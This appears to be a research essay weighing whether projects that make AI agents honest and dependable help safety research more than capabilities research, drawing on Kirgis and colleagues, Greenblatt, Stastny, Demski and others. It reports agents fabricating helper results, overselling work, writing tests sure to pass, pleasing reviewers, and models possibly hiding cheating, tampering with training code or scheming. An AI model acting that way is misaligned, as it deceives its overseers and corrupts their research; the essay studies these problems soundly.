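Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

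They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, they added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to rethink the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

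Dishonesty doesn't explain these failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check and caught every case. Some team members did think that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. Greenblatt similarly complains that agents barely try on such tasks, and an outside observer can't easily tell poor judgement from lack of effort.

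If the problem was judgement, an honest agent would have saved the researchers little time. It could have told them that its paper was weak, but they would still have had to do the research themselves. Under the earlier formula, delegation can't save time when the chance of success is close to zero, however honest the agent is.

The study also gives little support to the idea that agents find open-ended safety research harder than other open-ended research. The agents failed both at a question close to alignment, about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and at one about detecting changes in the data given to models that work with tables. Capabilities research would therefore meet the same obstacle to the extent that it depends on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much it does, because companies may be able to make most of their progress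 by improving clear scores.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. But the agents' papers were poor enough that a more neutral reviewer would probably have rejected them too, and a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. The team plans to repeat the experiment with stronger models.

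Trust work probably helps safety research most on tasks between these two extremes, where an agent has the skill to succeed but nobody can easily tell whether it has succeeded. A long experiment that an expert needs days to review might be an example. Neither study measures how much safety research is like this, and the result of the model of the two fields depends heavily on that share. The gain on hard-to-check work looked good because it let safety researchers delegate another 30% of their work. If only another 10% fell into this middle group, and capabilities researchers gained the same five points as before, the ratio would rise only from 0.63 to 0.65. Safety researchers would finish about two months' more research, and dangerous AI would still arrive five months sooner.

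## Which kinds of trust work favour safety research?

Trust work looks most promising for safety when it makes agents dependable on tasks that are hard to check. Several researchers have proposed such projects, though they disagree about what to build. Critics doubt that anyone can improve agents for safety research without improving them about as much for capabilities research.

### Leaving software to the companies

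In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt advises safety researchers to leave the everyday faults of coding agents to AI companies. He wants them to tackle the same faults on tasks that are very hard to check, so that agents become useful for conceptual research. He also wants them to make sure that each project is differential, meaning that either capabilities researchers are unlikely to do the work later anyway or having it sooner would help a good deal. He thinks this is tricky to ensure.

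The advice makes sense if companies would catch up much faster on software than on conceptual work. Suppose, for illustration, that each project in the table speeds up both safety and capabilities research by 10% until companies would have made the same progress without it.

| Project | Head start for safety research | Head start for capabilities research | Extra safety progress | Extra capabilities progress |
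|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports on coding | 3 months | 3 months | 0.3 months | 0.3 months |
| Honest reports on conceptual work | 24 months | 3 months | 2.4 months | 0.3 months |
| Better conceptual reasoning | 24 months | 24 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |

Honest reports on conceptual work favour safety research most, because capabilities teams benefit mainly when the honesty carries over to coding, where they would soon have had honest reports anyway. If companies can't yet produce better reasoning themselves, work that improves it helps their capabilities teams for as long as it helps safety researchers. The example exaggerates this difference, since capabilities researchers also rely on conceptual judgement, for instance when choosing which line of research to pursue. Honesty about such questions would help them for longer than three months.

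Greenblatt also thinks it is promising to push companies to move some effort from capabilities research to fixing these faults. He prefers this to working on the faults directly, unless those doing the work have thought hard about how to make it differential. This may be because the move takes staff away from capabilities research. If 20 of a company's 1,000 capabilities researchers switch to fixing overselling, capabilities research loses 2% of its staff, whereas it loses nobody if an outside researcher fixes the same fault. The switch would still speed up capabilities research if the better agents raised the output of the remaining 980 people by more than about 2%.

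He isn't very confident about any of this. Companies may not fix even the faults that cost them money, and he says this "creates a messy tradeoff" between speeding up AI and risking a handoff to agents that still have those faults.

Companies might also fix coding faults in dangerous ways. Greenblatt thinks they are fairly likely to start training models on real users' work, partly to stop the models from being lazy or cheating in obvious ways. But a model rewarded for the results of long real-world projects may learn to avoid ever being caught cheating, or try to tamper with the code that trains it. Companies also keep the training processes that produce the best behaviour in everyday use, and this selection could favour a scheming model. So a safety researcher could have good reason to study how companies fix coding faults, even if she expects the faults to disappear without her help.

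### Bringing forward the skills a handoff needs

Other proposals aim to improve agents' skill more than their trustworthiness. In a Redwood Research post on handoffs, Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become capable of doing all safety work earlier relative to when they gain more dangerous abilities. AI systems would then have longer to work on safety before the worst risks arrived, and people could hand this work over to weaker systems. The skills they have in mind are messy conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, making strategic decisions with little feedback, and weighing evidence well. They don't expect companies to prioritize these skills.

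Greenblatt and Stastny suggest starting training with tasks that need similar judgement but have clear scores, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. Developers could also collect a great deal of work and feedback from human experts, or try many kinds of training to find which improve the skill they want. Greenblatt and Stastny would mostly avoid making AI systems more useful in general, because success would clearly speed up AI progress. They might accept such work late in a period of very rapid progress if nothing else would remove the obstacle.

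Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a related proposal in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). He found language models much more helpful with programming than with technical alignment research. A model might write bad code, but he could keep pointing out the errors until the code worked. He wanted safety researchers to train models with their own feedback and keep checking that the models were improving specifically at safety research. He didn't want full automation to be the goal.

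A critic replied that people who plan data centres or study reinforcement learning would also like an AI that can work with them on complex topics. The critic saw the plan as building a generally useful AI and hoping that the right people used it first. Demski answered that feedback from safety researchers would mainly improve a model's help with safety research. He conceded that one of his ideas, teaching models to use proof assistants (programs that check every step of a mathematical proof), was closer to a general capability.

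### Fewer convincing mistakes

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Demski argued that safety researchers should help to reduce "slop", by which he meant AI output that looks plausible but is poor. When he asked models for new proofs, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and with each new model he took longer to find the mistake. He worried that an early powerful AI would produce a convincing but wrong plan for aligning its successors, and that a company would carry it out.

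Demski wants models to be "coherent" in a broad sense. A coherent model would apply its knowledge wherever it was relevant, so its understanding of human morality would also guide it when it wrote code. It would correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and it would know the limits of its knowledge. He suggests borrowing ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

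Demski expects this work to speed up capabilities research and thinks it may be worth doing anyway. He compares AI companies to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later, and the work to magic shoes that would make the teenager faster, but also wiser and quicker to notice the edge. Whether to hand over the shoes depends on how much they reduce the chance of a fall, and he considers the decision a tough one.

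One critic thought that reducing slop would bring useful safety skills and dangerous abilities forward by the same amount. The critic joked that if this helped, alignment researchers could get better AI by hibernating for six months. A reader defending Demski had in mind something more like bringing the useful skills forward by three days and the dangerous ones by one.

A simple calculation shows when that would be a good trade. Suppose people do one unit of safety research a day until AI becomes too dangerous, and AI adds m units a day once it has the skills to help. A project that brings those skills forward by a days, and dangerous AI forward by b days, changes the total amount of safety research by

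m(a − b) − b

The total rises only if a/b is greater than 1 + 1/m. If a/b is 3 (three days for one), AI has to add more than half as much as people do. If AI adds three times as much as people do, any a/b above 4/3 is enough. If a/b is 1, the total falls however much AI adds.

The critic expected the ratio to be close to one because they thought the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is that AI can't yet form correct, coherent pictures of complex subjects. Removing slop would remove that obstacle. The critic added that AI has to get past it eventually, and that doing so early would give people more time with better AI only if another obstacle, one that shrinks over the years, then delayed superintelligence. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but the critic thought there was already more than enough of it. They acknowledged that many people disagree, and anyone who does has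 more reason to support Demski's proposal.

Demski replied that today's models do very well on everything people can easily test and then fail abruptly on less familiar problems, so people trust them too much. People would be less likely to overtrust a model whose performance declined gradually as problems became less familiar. But a gradual decline helps only if companies listen when an AI says it doesn't know how to make its successor safe. Demski agreed that if companies would go ahead regardless, sharing almost any insight that advances capabilities would be a bad idea.

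### Strategy and mathematics

Wei Dai previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so they could guide people through the development of much more powerful AI. He thinks this may be too hard, and in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) he suggests improving AI's strategic judgement instead. An AI with good judgement might realise that it is too dangerous to let AI systems build ever more powerful successors, and help persuade people to pause. Good strategy is almost as hard to score as good philosophy, but people have a clearer idea of what it is and can build on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

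Wei Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI systems were misaligned, because better strategy would help them take power. One reader expected strategic judgement to improve along with general ability, and thought the work that wouldn't happen by default was making AI advice verifiable, so that people with different interests could all trust it. Another pointed out that many people already see the danger but can't coordinate a pause. Another worry was that companies would train their models not to give accurate warnings.

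Work on strategic skill probably favours safety research less than work on honesty does. OpenAI's staff still decide what its agents work on, so an AI that chose research priorities well would remove a limit on capabilities research. Researchers might reduce this risk by building AI tools that help groups of people plan, instead of AI systems that are good strategists themselves.

A May 2026 LessWrong post recommends preparing for AI that is very good at mathematics. Its author expected nearly superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher were June and December 2028. If both forecasts are right, there will be more than a year in which AI can prove almost anything researchers can state precisely, but can't yet take over AI research. The author wants to use that time to produce guarantees about AI systems,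 which are most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard. This would require better tools for turning safety questions into precise statements. It would also require organisations able to spend more than $100 million of computing on the results, and the author knew of almost nobody building them.

One argument is that mathematical theory will help safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can try many things and keep whatever works, whereas a safety method has to work every time. A commenter noted that theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years. Another commenter warned that a full understanding of how neural networks learn could still lead to better training methods, so theory may look harmless only because it is unfinished.

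A more basic objection is that hardly any important questions about AI safety are mathematical problems yet. Finding the right concepts has to come first, and that is most of the work. The author agreed that alignment needs conceptual insight more than it needs guarantees, but expected that making proofs easier to produce would help people test their concepts faster. That seems plausible for questions already close to mathematics, such as how to break a neural network into simpler parts, but much less plausible for questions about an AI's goals.

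### Do narrow improvements stay narrow?

The 2026 LessWrong post on work that needs calendar time argues against training AI in the skills that safety research lacks, because capabilities research lacks mostly the same skills. Current AI systems weigh evidence badly, struggle with messy concepts and are unreliable when there is no right answer to check against.

The author accepts that skill at philosophy would probably help safety more, but doubts that anyone can improve it without improving messy reasoning in general. Even if someone could, others might use the same method on other skills. For example, asking a model to "think step by step", which once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, worked on a wide range of problems and helped inspire today's reasoning models. Similarly, training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

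The author would reconsider if shown narrow skills that someone had improved in a language model without using any general mechanism that works elsewhere. The evidence so far doesn't show this. According to the May 2026 post, AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in AI research, so progress in one field doesn't automatically bring equal progress in another. But companies can use the same basic approach, rewarding correct answers, wherever a program can check the result.

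Chen and colleagues' agents come closer, because when they had only one test of a fault to work on, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. But the agents were changing a model's behaviour rather than adding a skill, and such a narrow improvement isn't much use to anyone. Greenblatt has also heard that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less than Claude does but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. If so, honesty can improve without a matching gain in skill, although this evidence is second-hand and doesn't show what caused the difference.

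The author's standard may be too strict, because people can adapt almost any training method to another purpose. How much effort the adaptation takes matters more. A capabilities team can copy a new training algorithm with almost no effort, but it would gain little from a large collection of safety researchers' comments on alignment arguments, since it already has the idea of collecting expert comments. So Demski's plan to train models on feedback from safety researchers looks safer than his search for a general way to make models coherent. The plan would still do harm if the trained model became much better at other research too.

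Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal is more exposed to the objection because it relies on skills carrying over. They hope, for example, that practice at forecasting would partly improve an AI's judgement on questions that nobody can score. They also think different kinds of training will very likely carry over to one another substantially by the time a handoff is possible. Training that carried over from forecasting to alignment strategy would probably also help an AI choose between capabilities projects. If it didn't carry over to alignment strategy, it would do little for safety. Honesty partly avoids this problem because it can spread to tasks on which companies were about to make AIs honest anyway.

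### Publishing less

Researchers can limit how much capabilities teams gain from their work by publishing less of it. The author who objects to training these skills recommends that people doing risky research decide in advance what to do with dangerous findings and ask others to look for ways the research could cause harm. But secrecy may not last, since even a vague description of a method can let someone else reproduce it.

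Demski and one of his readers disagreed about how widely to share methods for reducing slop. The reader wanted to share them with only a few trusted people at first. They might then take the methods to the leading companies once those companies had perhaps two to eight months left before competitors' AI began to improve itself rapidly. The reader guessed that the companies could keep the methods to themselves for a few months, or about a year.

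Demski thought this plan was doomed. He expected outsiders to find it harder to show anything significant as training runs became more expensive. By then, companies might also have settled on a convincing but inadequate safety plan, and nobody would notice a better one. The reader replied that researchers could get companies' attention with a small model that was more than ten times as efficient as existing ones. But a capabilities team would want that gain too, so a demonstration impressive enough to persuade a company could also greatly accelerate AI capabilities.

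Tests are easier to withhold than training methods. A training method can't make the strongest agents more honest until it reaches the companies that train them, and their capabilities teams will then benefit too. With a test, a researcher can publish how often each model overstates what it has done and keep the questions private, so companies can't train their models on them.

Unpublished research can be useful for testing AIs. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unreleased conceptual work. Researchers could ask an AI to reproduce or improve on this work, knowing that the answers weren't in its training data.

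### Five projects compared

The table rates five projects on how much they would help each kind of research and whether companies would do them. An asterisk marks a judgement that none of the researchers discussed here makes directly.

| Project | Benefit to safety research | Benefit to capabilities research | Would companies do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curbing reward hacking in coding agents | Moderate* | Large* | Mostly |
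| Honest failure reports on conceptual work | Large | Small to moderate* | Probably not enough |
| Tests that measure overselling | Large if they cover hard-to-check tasks* | Moderate if companies train on them* | For coding, yes; for disputed questions, probably not* |
| Reducing models' awareness of being tested | Moderate* | Small | Partly* |
| Proof tools | Large only if researchers can state their questions precisely | Small now, disputed for later | Better provers, yes*; tools for stating safety questions, hardly |

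Reward hacking in coding agents is the weakest choice for an outside researcher, since companies are already working to reduce it. An outsider could instead study whether a company's fix removes the cheating or teaches the model to hide it.

Training agents to report failures in conceptual work honestly would help safety research more, but it is much harder. Experts often disagree about whether an argument succeeds, so they can't just mark the agent's account of it as true or false. A researcher could begin with claims that people can check, such as whether the agent read the papers it cites or answered every objection it was given. Companies may also have a reason to avoid part of this work. Greenblatt and Stastny note that an AI with good judgement might tell a company's staff that the company is being reckless, which gives the company an incentive to train the AI not to.

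Honest reports wouldn't make up for a poor measure of success. A few years ago, many interpretability researchers used methods that explained perhaps 40–60% of some behaviour. The results looked impressive, but safety may depend on the last 1%. An agent could report such a figure truthfully, and researchers could still overestimate their progress.

Tests of overselling could compare an agent's report with a record of what it did. Greenblatt found that agents avoided trying out a whole program and wrote narrow tests that were sure to pass, so a good test of overselling might count skipped checks as well as false claims. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest studying behaviour on tasks nobody can check by training models with deliberately weaker supervision. Researchers could then measure how the models behave on tasks that the weak supervisors can't check but better ones can.

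Any such test loses value once agents learn to satisfy it. Greenblatt noticed that AI reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents had used regular reviews to decide what to work on. The agents had apparently become better at pleasing reviewers, even ones that worked somewhat differently. An independent group that keeps its questions private and replaces them often could give more reliable results than a company that tests its own models.

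Making models less aware of tests wouldn't directly make agents more honest or reliable. But a company that finds its safety tests more believable may delegate more, so capabilities research would get some benefit. Greenblatt and Stastny note that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. They suggest that testers could even build an entire fake world for the model. Companies have mixed incentives because they need tests they can believe, but a believable bad result could delay a release.

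Work on proof tools favours safety research mainly when it helps people state safety questions as mathematics, since AI companies will probably improve their models' ability to prove theorems anyway. The people building these tools would still need support from those companies, which will probably control most of the AI labour available for alignment research. A company is unlikely to devote much of that labour to theoretical work if its staff can't see its value.
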